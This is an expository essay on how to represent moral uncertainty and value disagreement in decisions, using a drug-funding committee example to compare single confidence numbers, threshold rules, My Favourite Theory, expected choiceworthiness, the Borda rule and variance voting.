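# Representing moral uncertainty in decisions under value disagreement

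## What is uncertainty about values, and how does it differ from disagreement?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. A person can know exactly what each act would bring about and still not know which to choose. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows that it would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years, but does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. In another example, a government is considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would leave people alive now worse off and future people better off, but they do not know how to weigh one group against the other.

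According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act under moral uncertainty. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained modern discussion began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

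Anyone who has to act while unsure about values needs a way to state that uncertainty. They can give a single number, such as "70 per cent confident that this is the right option", or a structured description that separates the moral theories being considered, what is at stake on each of them, the facts, and the people involved. How much information the single number loses depends on what the uncertainty is about, and "uncertainty" can refer to several quite different conditions.

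### Five things a committee may be unsure of or split over

Suppose a health committee can fund only one of two drugs. Option A helps more patients, but option B helps the sickest. The chair reports that the committee is "uncertain", which could mean any of five things.

The members may be unsure of the facts. Perhaps nobody knows how many patients option A would help, or whether option B works in the most severe cases. We can state these questions without making any moral claims, and a trial or better records would answer them.

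They may instead agree on every figure but be unsure which moral theory is right, which a trial can't settle. On one theory, they should produce the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. On another, called prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Or they may be certain that the number of patients and the severity of illness both matter, but not know how much of one to give up for the other. This is close to uncertainty between theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone torn between maximising welfare and a weighted sum of welfare and beauty, and notes that one could equally describe her as certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. The distinction therefore depends partly on how one describes a state of mind. It is still useful, because members can start to discuss how to trade off two values only once they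 accept that both matter.

The committee also needs a rule for making a choice based on its beliefs, and it may be unsure which rule to use. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) imagines an agent who reads two philosophers. One advises her to take the option most likely to be permissible. The other advises her to take the option with the highest expected moral value, which is the average of an option's value under each moral theory, weighted by her confidence in that theory. The two rules recommend different options in her case, and she chooses a third.

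Finally, the members may all be confident but hold different views. The chair must then decide how to handle the disagreement, whether by holding a vote, looking for a bargain, consulting patients or continuing the discussion. Real committees often have several of these problems at once, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. More trial data can help establish whether the drug works, which a vote cannot do, but the data will not persuade a member who thinks the sickest patients should come first whatever the numbers.

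### The basic terms

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as exact numbers for convenience, without assuming that people's beliefs are that precise. They use *moral theory* mainly for a complete view, such as a form of utilitarianism, but also for a partial view or a single contested claim, for example that killing is no worse than letting die.

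*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option if a given theory is true. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* uses this word instead of "utility" or "value" because those suggest that only good outcomes matter, which is false under some of the theories being considered. Some theories may only rank the options, while others also support claims about how much better one option is than another.

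The *stakes* under a theory are the difference in choiceworthiness between the options. If total benefit is all that matters, options A and B may be nearly equal, so the choice matters little. But if the sickest have a special claim, passing them over may be a serious wrong. Stakes are independent of credence, so they may be highest under a theory that a member thinks improbable.

A *value weight* is the importance of one value relative to another in an overall ranking. For example, the weight on severity determines how many moderately ill patients must be helped to count for as much as helping one gravely ill patient. A weight is easy to confuse with a credence, because "I put 30 per cent on severity" could express either. But a member can be certain that severity matters and still give it little weight, or doubt that it matters but think that, if it does, it matters enormously.

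### Disagreement is a relation between people

*Value disagreement* occurs when people hold different moral views or weigh the same values differently. Uncertainty about values occurs within one person, and each can occur without the other. If half of a committee is certain that option A is right and the other half is certain that option B is right, the committee is as divided as it can be, though no member is unsure which option is right. An official who decides alone and finds the case for each option equally strong is as unsure as she can be, even though no one disagrees with her.

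Option A has half the support in both cases, but the sensible next step differs. The official has reason to look for an argument that would persuade her of one view, and to favor a compromise that is nearly best on both. The members who are certain have neither reason, so if they accept a compromise, it is because they need each other's votes or think they owe each other something.

Disagreement can be a reason for uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that it usually is. Equally intelligent and reflective people differ on many moral questions. When two such people disagree, one may have intuitions, experiences or arguments that would change the other's mind, or one may be biased or have made a mistake. They add that people are generally overconfident, citing research in which people who claimed to be 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. That research did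 not test moral judgements, and they concede that nobody can check fundamental moral beliefs against a record of right answers, so applying it to ethics is an inference from other subjects.

Disagreement may not always call for uncertainty. Conciliationism is, roughly, the view that one should become less confident when an epistemic peer (someone equally well placed to judge the matter) disagrees. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) argues that in the deepest moral disagreements we have no grounds for judging the other side to be our peers, so conciliationism does not require us to suspend judgement. It may well require agnosticism on harder questions, such as the correct theory of right action or whether the death penalty is ever justified. The drug committee's disagreement seems closer to these harder questions. Its members presumably agree on a great deal, including that illness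 is bad and that every patient counts for something, which lets each regard the others as competent.

Weatherson discusses a case from D. Moller in which Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans, one of which would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think the other plan is permissible, but four think the convenient one would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson thinks Frank's response should depend on why the four object. If they know something about the plan's effects that Frank does not, he should listen, because he would be heeding a factual risk. If they know only what he knows and object because they are committed Kantians, Weatherson thinks Frank should give their dissent no weight. MacAskill and colleagues could not accept this second claim, because they also count arguments and intuitions as evidence. But both sides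 can agree that the first thing to find out is whether the dissenters know something about the plan's effects that Frank does not.

A colleague's dissent is evidence to the extent that she reached it through something relevant that one has not yet considered, such as an unfamiliar argument or years of experience on the ward. Five colleagues repeating the same lecture provide little more evidence than one. Once the members have shared all their relevant arguments and experience, and each has adjusted as far as seems reasonable, their remaining disagreement provides no further evidence. They still have to find a fair way to settle their conflict over the shared budget.

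Unlike the weight of evidence, a member's fair claim to a vote does not depend on how likely she is to be right. She keeps it even if everyone else thinks she is mistaken. Political philosophers known as public reason liberals go further and hold that a state may act only in ways that it can justify to all reasonable people. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, concluded that moral uncertainty by itself supports this principle only *pro tanto*, meaning that the principle counts for something but can be overridden when the moral stakes are high. Peter, in *Truth and Uncertainty in Political Justification*, raises a hard case: if eating meat really were akin to genocide, would a state not be right to ban it, even though its officials could not be sure?

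### Does moral uncertainty change what one ought to do?

Most philosophers accept that factual uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. Suppose a doctor has one drug that will almost cure her patient and two others, one of which would cure him completely and one of which would kill him, and she cannot tell those two apart. There is a clear sense in which she ought to give the first drug, although it is certain not to be the best of the three. MacAskill and colleagues construct a similar case involving moral uncertainty. Susan has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Giving it all to Anne produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to Charlotte produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for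 nothing, splitting scores 49 against a best possible 50. If it counts fully, splitting scores 98 against 100. Splitting is therefore slightly wrong on both views, while each alternative is extremely wrong on one of them, and MacAskill and colleagues judge that Susan would be morally reckless not to split.

Weatherson denies that moral recklessness is a wrong, though he admits that his conclusion is not intuitive. He compares Carla, who sweetens a cake for a fundraiser from an unmarked bottle that might hold arsenic, with Martha, who orders steak although she is not quite certain that eating meat is permissible. Carla does wrong even if the bottle turns out to hold syrup, whereas Martha does nothing wrong if eating meat is in fact permissible. They differ, he argues, in what could motivate them to be careful. Carla can think of the people who might die. Martha already knows what happens to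 cows and, by hypothesis, is right not to put their interests above her dinner, so only a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be, could make her order tofu. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling that motive a fetish, because good people care about their children, honesty and justice, not about rightness as such.

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that what a person should do usually depends on her beliefs about non-moral matters together with the true morality. Her general argument starts from the premise that people are blameworthy only if they did what they should not have done given their state of mind. If moral beliefs settled what one should do, a person certain of a false moral view would therefore be blameless in acting on it. But a member of a Mafia "family" who sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent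 people is a paradigm of someone to blame. Harman also gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he should, but a conservative speaker has left him 10 per cent sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the feared wrong is grave enough, anyone who thinks that moral credences bear on action must tell Bob to refuse. Harman holds that he should keep his promise, though she grants that how plausible this seems depends partly on whether holding a false moral view excuses a person. On her view, once the members of the drug committee know the facts, they ought to fund whichever option really is better, whatever their credences in moral theories.

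The standard reply is that, whatever morality requires, one can still ask what it is rational for a conscientious person to do given her moral beliefs. A conscientious person tries to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and minds serious wrongs more than minor ones. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but that it might. The risotto is no worse on one view and better on the other, so choosing the foie gras would make no sense if she cares about acting rightly. They answer the fetishism objection by saying that a person can care both about suffering and about whether she is acting rightly. Someone indifferent to the rightness of her acts would have nothing to prompt her to change when she discovered that she had been wrong.

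Harman anticipates this move. She says that if the further question is about Bob's whole state of mind, she has already answered it. If it is only about what follows from part of his state of mind, she thinks the answer may be true but uninteresting, like the answer to what Nora should believe about the earth's age if she goes by her friend Tom, who says 6,000 years, and ignores the scientists.

Whether the answer is uninteresting surely depends on who is asking. Someone assigning blame afterwards may have little use for Bob's credences, but someone who must choose now and cannot look up the true theory can follow the advice "do what is really right" only by acting on some belief about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Podgorski's argument that when a person's moral and factual beliefs are not probabilistically independent, disregarding her moral beliefs will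 sometimes lead her to an act that is certain to be morally worse than another she could have chosen. Harman's cases still have some force against this reply, because a man can be perfectly faithful to his moral beliefs and do something dreadful. Being rational in this sense therefore does not guarantee acting well.

The denial applies less to committees than it first appears to. Weatherson says that he is not arguing about public policy, and he remarks of Frank that "a dean is not a dictator", meaning that the head of an institution has a duty to reflect its viewpoints as well as his own and to consider what his advisers report. A health committee spending public money is in much the same position.

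## What does a single confidence number leave out?

The chair of the health committee reports that she is "0.7 confident that option A is better". She has told her listeners how likely A is to be better than B, but not how much better, or what would make B the better option. Four committees with quite different problems could truthfully make the same report, even though one of them ought to fund B.

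### Four committees behind the same number

One committee is unsure which of two moral theories is right. It has credence 0.7 in T1, which counts only total benefit and puts A ahead by 10 units of choiceworthiness, and credence 0.3 in T2, which gives the sickest a special claim and puts B ahead by 10. Assuming for now that a unit means the same on both theories, A's expected lead, weighted by credence, is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the committee should fund A.

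Another committee has the same two credences, but its members think that passing over the sickest is a grave wrong if T2 is true, which puts B ahead by 50 under T2. A's expected lead is then 7 − 15 = −8, so this committee should fund B, even though it is as confident as the other committee that A is better.

In another case, the members have no moral doubts and agree on how to value every outcome, but they do not know whether the benefits of option A last beyond a year. They think there is a 0.7 probability that the benefits last, in which case A is ahead by 10. If the benefits fade, B is ahead by 10. A's expected lead is again 4, so they should fund A.

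Finally, a committee may agree on the facts, and agree that the number of patients and the severity of their illness both matter, but not know how to weigh one against the other. A leads by 7 on patients helped and B leads by 3 on severity. If *w* is the weight on severity and 1 − *w* the weight on patients, A's overall lead is 7(1 − *w*) − 3*w*, or 10(0.7 − *w*). The members regard every value of *w* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so there is a 0.7 chance that *w* is below 0.7 and A is better. The average value of *w* is 0.5, so A's expected lead is 2 and this committee should also fund A.

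These committees should look for different things before they vote. The one with equal stakes on its two theories needs moral argument about whether being worse off strengthens a patient's claim. Where B's lead on T2 is 50, the members should switch to A if an argument raises their credence in T1 above 0.83. They should also switch if their credences stay the same but an argument persuades them that passing over the sickest is a less serious wrong than they feared, and this lowers B's lead on T2 below about 23. The committee that is unsure how long the benefits last needs medical evidence. The members who are unsure of the weight should discuss how much severity counts, and they can stop once they know whether the weight is above or below 0.7.

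MacAskill and colleagues argue that the source of a doubt should make no difference to the choice itself. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which attributes make something a person. They find it implausible that the answer could affect what she should eat, and even less plausible that she must discover it before she decides. This fits the two committees whose expected lead is 4. But if Sophie has time to investigate, she does need to know which kind of doubt she has, because she would study animal science to resolve one and philosophy to resolve the other. Harman would reject the claim about choice, since she thinks that factual doubts bear on what a person should do but moral doubts don't. She would therefore ask whether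 the doubt is factual or moral, which the chair's report omits.

### When the number is enough

With two options and two theories, the condition is short. Let *p* be the credence in T1, let *s*₁ be A's lead on T1, and let *s*₂ be B's lead on T2. A's expected lead is *ps*₁ − (1 − *p*)*s*₂. Setting this above zero and rearranging gives the rule: choose A when

*p* > *s*₂ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

If the stakes are equal, the threshold for choosing A is 0.5, so a confidence of 0.7 is enough. If B's lead is 50 and A's is 10, the threshold is 50/60, or about 0.83, and 0.7 is too low.

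In terms of odds, the rule is to choose A when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *s*₂/*s*₁. A credence of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, so A remains the right choice as long as the stakes on T2 are less than about 2.3 times those on T1. A listener who knows the stakes are below that limit needs nothing more from the chair. At a credence of 0.99, the stakes on T2 could be almost 99 times those on T1 before the choice changed. For any credence below 1, though, a large enough ratio of stakes would change the choice.

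The rule also covers more than two theories, or a continuous range of weights. In these cases, *s*₁ is A's average lead where A is better, and *s*₂ is B's average lead where B is better. For the committee that is unsure of the weight, *w* averages 0.35 in the range below 0.7, so *s*₁ is 3.5. It averages 0.85 in the range above 0.7, so *s*₂ is 1.5.

| Version | Source of the doubt | A's average lead when A is better | B's average lead when B is better | Confidence needed to choose A | Choice at 0.7 |
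|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal stakes | Which theory is right | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | A |
| 2. Unequal stakes | Which theory is right | 10 | 50 | 0.83 | B |
| 3. Unknown fact | Whether the benefits last | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | A |
| 4. Unknown weight | How much severity counts | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | A |

The low threshold for the unknown weight depends on how the members spread their credence over possible weights. If the drugs were the same but the members were instead 70 per cent sure that the weight on severity is 0.65 and 30 per cent sure that it is 1, the chair would still report 0.7 confidence that A is better. But A would be ahead by only 0.5 in the likelier case and behind by 3 in the other, so its expected lead would be 0.35 − 0.9 = −0.55, and the members should fund B.

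Most people already weigh factual risks this way. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that we wear seatbelts even though we think a crash is unlikely, because so much is at stake. He also describes a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has credence 0.6 in a view that favours her family, on which giving to them scores 60 and giving to a malaria charity scores 40. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving to the charity scores 1,000 and giving to her family scores 10. The stakes are 20 on the first view and 990 on the second. By the threshold rule, she should give to her family only if her credence in the family view is above 990/1,010, or about 0.98. Reporting that she is "60 per cent confident in giving to family" would badly mislead an adviser who had not seen the scores.

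People usually have moral and factual doubts at the same time. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* (MichaelA, 2020) describes Devon, who is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. Devon has credence 0.75 in a theory that ignores the suffering of fish and 0.25 in one that counts it. He would probably enjoy the fish more, but he thinks buying it has an 80 per cent chance of causing harm to fish, compared with 10 per cent for the tofu. That harm scores −100 on the theory that counts it. The expected scores are −10.5 for the fish and 2.5 for the tofu, so he should buy the tofu.

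MichaelA calls this "factoring out" the uncertainty, and the method shows how a fact can change Devon's choice without changing his stated confidence. His extra enjoyment of the fish is worth 4.5 on both theories. The expected extra harm is 25 (the harm of 100 multiplied by his credence of 0.25) times the extra probability of harm. That probability is now 0.7, so the expected extra harm is 17.5 and he should buy the tofu. If he learns that his purchase has little effect on fishing, and that the extra probability is only 0.1, the expected extra harm falls to 2.5 and he should buy the fish. In both cases the theory that counts fish favours tofu and the other favours fish, so he is 0.75 confident that the fish curry is better.

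With a third option, a list of confidence numbers can rule out the best choice. Suppose the committee with equal stakes could also split its budget, and that the split scores 9 on both theories, while on each theory the favoured drug scores 10 and the other scores 0. The committee's confidence that each option is best is 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for the split, but the split has the highest expected score, at 9 compared with 7 for A and 3 for B. Susan's choice to divide the medicine between her two patients has the same structure. MacAskill and colleagues use her case to question the philosopher Jacob Ross's view that the main question under moral uncertainty is which theory to accept as a guide. Susan shouldn't accept either of her theories, they argue, because the option she ought to choose is wrong on both.

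### How sure, and how much it matters

Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, which first appeared in 2002, separates the features of a moral judgement that the chair's number conflates. Lenman (2003) summarises Smith's terms in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. *Certitude* is a person's confidence in her judgement, *importance* is the strength of the relative desirability she attributes to things, and *robustness* is the stability of her confidence when she receives new information.

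Certitude and importance vary independently. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone may be nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value but much less certain that living an autonomous life has great value. In the drug example, credence in a theory measures certitude and the size of one option's lead over the other measures importance, so the threshold rule needs both.

A single confidence number also leaves out robustness, which is how well a judgement would hold up under further evidence and argument. A person who takes strong moral opinions from whichever newspaper she read last has high certitude but little robustness. Someone else may start with a very low credence that insects have rights, having seen little evidence, and hold the same credence after studying the question for years. Her certitude is unchanged, but her judgement is far more robust. Similarly, two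 chairs could both report 0.7, one after a first glance at the papers and the other after a month of argument. The difference does not matter if they must vote today, but if they can wait, the first has much more reason to expect further discussion to change her mind.

Smith was criticising *non-cognitivism*, the view that a moral judgement is a desire or something like one, not a belief. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, recalls that early defenders such as A. J. Ayer denied that calling an action right or wrong states any fact. The criticism matters for representing moral uncertainty because, if a moral judgement were an attitude with only one measurable strength, a single number might be all there was to report.

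For cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are beliefs, certitude is the degree of the belief and importance is part of what the person believes. Non-cognitivists who treat moral judgements as desires have only the desire's strength to represent both. If a committee member strongly desires to help the sickest, the strength of her desire can represent how certain she is that they have a special claim or how weighty she thinks the claim is, but not both.

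One way non-cognitivists have tried to find a second dimension is to add a desire about desires. How strongly Mary desires to keep her promises would stand for importance, and how strongly she desires to have that desire would stand for certitude. MacAskill and colleagues ask why the roles should not be reversed. They also note that credence has a maximum of 1, while no one has explained what it would be to desire something completely. And if a demon threatened Mary's family unless she desired to keep her promises, she might strongly want that desire while remaining unsure whether she had any reason to keep them.

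Other philosophers treat a moral judgment as a desire combined with a belief. On the simplest version, a utilitarian who judges that vegetarianism is right approves of whatever maximises happiness and believes that vegetarianism does so. The strength of the approval can represent importance, and the degree of belief certitude. But the belief is about a matter of fact, so the account can't represent the doubt of a utilitarian who is certain that vegetarianism maximises happiness but unsure whether maximising happiness is what makes an act right.

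Lenman tries to make room for moral uncertainty by treating moral beliefs as beliefs about an improved version of oneself, perhaps one who is fully informed and clever. Someone who wonders whether lying is wrong is then wondering whether this improved self would disapprove of it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the non-cognitivist must describe the improved self in non-moral terms to avoid circularity, and that for any such description one can still ask whether what that person approves of is right. In 2007 Ridge proposed that certitude depends partly on how strongly one desires to act as an ideal adviser would approve, relative to one's other desires. MacAskill and colleagues object that falling in love, or developing a stronger taste for ice cream, would then make a person less certain of her moral views. If Ridge measured the desire by its absolute strength instead, depression would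 have the same effect, as he recognised.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli offers a more elaborate structure, borrowed from Mark Schroeder. In this structure, to think that murder is wrong is to *be for* blaming people for murder, where being for is a general practical attitude. How strongly someone is for blaming represents how sure they are that an act is wrong, and the severity of the blame represents how wrong they think it is. Someone who is strongly for mildly blaming tax evaders is very sure that evasion is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for severely blaming people who eat factory-farmed chicken suspects that they are doing something terrible.

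This does separate certitude from importance, so the remaining objections concern whether "being for" behaves as certitude should. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a utilitarian who is certain that murder is wrong but opposes blaming murderers because blame reduces happiness. They add that listlessness would weaken the attitude without making a person less sure of her views. Sepielli sets the top of the scale by saying that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming", just as everyone is certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong. But then anyone who is almost sure that breaking promises is wrong must prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and MacAskill and colleagues can't see how such a preference could guide action. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* offers another reply, describing moral doubt as ambivalence, a conflict among one's attitudes. Ambivalence takes over the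 role of certitude, and the paper argues that it calls for a different response because it differs from uncertain belief.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the problem is surprisingly hard for non-cognitivists to solve, though perhaps not impossible. The committee need not wait for a solution, because the leading non-cognitivists accept that people can be more or less certain of a moral judgement and are trying to explain how. The dispute is therefore no reason for the chair to merge the two quantities in her report.

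### Following the likeliest theory

A committee could still ignore importance on principle. In 1996 the philosopher Edward Gracely proposed that a person who is unsure about ethical theories should act on the one most likely to be right. Critics named this rule *My Favourite Theory*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that it resembles what many people do when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. Under this rule, the committee would fund A whether B's lead on T2 was 10 or 50.

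The usual objection to My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory one finds most likely, is that it is reckless when a less likely theory has much higher stakes. Gustafsson gives a case in which going up scores 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while going down scores 4 on both. Going up has the higher expected score only if credence in T1 is above 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. Someone with credence 0.6 in T1 who follows My Favourite Theory will still go up, accepting a 0.4 chance of losing 3 units for a 0.6 chance of gaining 1.

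But the objection assumes that a unit on T1 is worth the same as a unit on T2, and moral theories don't include a rate for converting between their units. As Makins explains, the scores of a single theory normally have no fixed zero or unit, so we can multiply them all by five without changing what the theory implies. If we multiply the scores on T2 by five in the equal-stakes version of the drug example, we get the unequal-stakes version. Anyone who thinks that comparisons between theories are meaningless must therefore regard these as the same case. My Favourite Theory treats them alike, and its defenders count this as its main merit. Gustafsson uses total and average utilitarianism to illustrate how hard it is to find a conversion rate. If one unit of average well-being counted the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view would carry almost no weight in most choices, and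 any other rate seems arbitrary.

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman amended My Favourite Theory in 2014 to repair two defects. First, if the original rule lets someone evenly divided between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view follow either, it permits her to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish herself for it on Thursday. Second, it gives no reason to avoid an option that one's favourite theory permits and another theory condemns, even when both theories permit a different option. Under the amended rule, when theories are tied for most credible, one may not act on a theory that one has violated more recently than the others. If the favourite theory is indifferent between options, one follows the next most credible theory.

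A harder problem is how to count theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival view, who is deciding whether to kill one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. She then distinguishes two forms of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both still favour killing, but the rival view now has the highest credence, so she must refrain. The drug committee could reverse its decision in the same way by dividing its 0.7 in T1 among three ways of measuring benefit, all of which favour A. Its confidence that A is better would still be 0.7. The chair's single number is more stable here than My Favourite Theory because it doesn't depend on how the theories are divided.

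Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Tracy, who has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, but does not know exactly how much extra weight to give the worse off. Her 0.98 is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism, which count as separate theories because they differ in a few rare cases. Every version favours an equal distribution in the choice she faces. My Favourite Theory still has her follow utilitarianism, which she thinks is almost certainly false, because no single version of prioritarianism has as much credence.

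Tracy could choose whichever option is most likely to be right, a rule known as *My Favourite Option*. This rule fits a report like the chair's most directly. Gustafsson argues that the critics face a dilemma. If they rely on My Favourite Option, their rule is vulnerable to *value pumps*, sequences of choices that follow the rule at every step and leave a person worse off than she need have been. If they instead feel that the 98 versions belong together, they already accept that theories can be grouped non-arbitrarily, and My Favourite Theory can use the same grouping. He adds that a principle against following very improbable theories would only be a weaker form of My Favourite Option and would be vulnerable in the same way. I think the second half of the dilemma is more awkward for defenders of My Favourite Theory than Gustafsson allows.

 

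The rule gives Tracy no definite advice until someone states a principle for grouping theories. Christian Tarsney proposes grouping theories whose scores we can compare with one another, then following the most credible group. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Tracy still has the same problem if we can't compare the prioritarian versions.

Gustafsson himself now rejects My Favourite Theory, for a reason that requires no exchange rate. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in each of T1 and T2, and you are about to read a new paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, though you don't know which. You will then choose between going up and going down. If the paper supports T1, going up will score 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it supports T2, going up will score 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. Going down always scores 4 on both. Either way, going up will be better by one unit on the theory you then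 favour, so My Favourite Theory requires you to go up whichever theory the paper supports.

The probability that T1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of T1 gives a 0.6 chance that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true. So if T1 is true, always going up has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down scores 4. By symmetry, the figures are the same if T2 is true. You can therefore see in advance that always going up is worse in expectation on every theory you take seriously, and each comparison uses only one theory's scores.

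You could avoid this by settling on a plan before you read the paper and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that you would then ignore moral evidence, and that nothing makes the earlier moment special. He concedes that it is odd for the stakes to depend on what the paper argues, and gives a more complex case in which they don't. The argument also counts against My Favourite Option, and so against acting on the chair's 0.7 alone. Gustafsson concludes that a rule can avoid the problem only by comparing stakes across theories or by letting options that are no longer available affect the choice.

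## How do credences in moral theories yield a choice?

A committee that wants its choice to reflect both stakes and credences needs a way to combine them for any number of options and theories. The best-known proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Decision theorists handle risk by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, and this proposal extends that method to moral theories. The threshold rule for two options is a special case of this proposal.

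### Calculating the weighted sum

The decision-maker lists her options, which must exclude one another and cover everything she could choose. She then lists the moral theories she takes seriously and gives each a credence, so that the credences add up to 1. For each theory she needs a choiceworthiness function, which assigns every option a number, higher for more choiceworthy options. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

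EC(A) = P(T₁)c₁(A) + P(T₂)c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(A),

where P(T₁) is her credence in the first theory, c₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness on that theory, and so on. She should choose the option with the highest total.

Makins describes a lottery winner who can give to a malaria charity or to her family. The charity's total is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and her family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, where the first term in each sum comes from the impartial view and the second from the family view. She should therefore give to the charity.

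The main argument for the rule is that we use the same decision theory for the weather, elections and financial markets, so we would need a special reason to use a different one for morality. One possible reason is that a fundamental moral claim, if true, is necessarily true, so it makes no sense to speak of its chances. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. The thousandth digit of π is either necessarily 7 or necessarily not 7, but someone who has not worked it out should have credence 0.1 that it is 7, and should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. They admit that standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, and that it will have to be revised to allow for this kind of doubt.

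A more damaging problem is that a theory's scores have no fixed unit. If we divide both scores on the impartial view by 100, the view stays the same but the recommendation changes.

| Option and scale | Impartial view (0.4) | Family view (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, original scores | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family, original scores | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Charity, impartial scores divided by 100 | 10 | 40 | 28 |
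| Family, impartial scores divided by 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 36.04 |

Any divisor above 33 has this effect. Adding a constant doesn't change the choice, because raising both scores on the impartial view by 500 raises both totals by 200. The winner therefore needs to know how large a unit on one theory is in terms of the other, but she doesn't need a common zero. A shopper comparing a price in pounds with a price in dollars also needs an exchange rate, and can look it up.

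Makins distinguishes two reasons for doubting that one moral theory's units of value can be converted into another's. His *Reference Problem* is that the theories may measure different things, such as welfare and rights. The *Scale Problem* is that each theory has its own arbitrary unit, even when the theories agree about what matters, as Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism do.

### What if the theories contain less information?

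MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the decision-maker can determine it, and propose other rules for when she can't. If her theories only rank the options, she should use the Borda rule. If she can also compare the sizes of the gaps between options within each theory, but not across theories, she should use variance voting.

The Borda rule comes from the study of elections and is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, the one that a theory ranks highest gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the lowest gets 1. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the points from each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results.

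A ranking doesn't show when second place is nearly as good as first, and this matters for the drug committee that could split its budget. The committee has credence 0.7 in a theory that ranks A first, the split second and B last, and 0.3 in a theory with the reverse ranking. A gets 2.4 points, the split 2 and B 1.6, so by points the committee should fund A. But the split had by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, because it scored 9 out of 10 on both theories.

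In this simple form, the rule's result also depends on how many options the committee lists. If it can choose only A or B, A wins by 1.7 points to 1.3. But suppose an official adds two slightly worse ways of supplying drug B, which both theories rank just below B. On the theory with credence 0.7, A gets 4 points and B gets 3. On the theory with credence 0.3, B gets 4 and A gets 1. B now wins by 3.3 to 3.1, although nobody has learned anything new about either drug.

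*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* objects that assigning evenly spaced points to a theory's ranking adds quantities that the theory never contained. If the options are giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school, then points of 3, 2 and 1 make the difference between the two donations as large as the difference between donating $4,999 and bombing the school. The paper also questions whether anyone should have credence in a theory that merely ranks these options, since an adequate theory would surely imply that the bombing is far worse than either donation.

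Variance voting preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between each theory's scores. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from the mean, which measures how spread out they are. The decision-maker stretches or compresses each theory's scores until their variance is 1, then maximises expected choiceworthiness using the new scores. If a theory scores all the options equally, she leaves its scores unchanged. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that the aim is for any two theories in which she has the same credence to have the same influence on the result.

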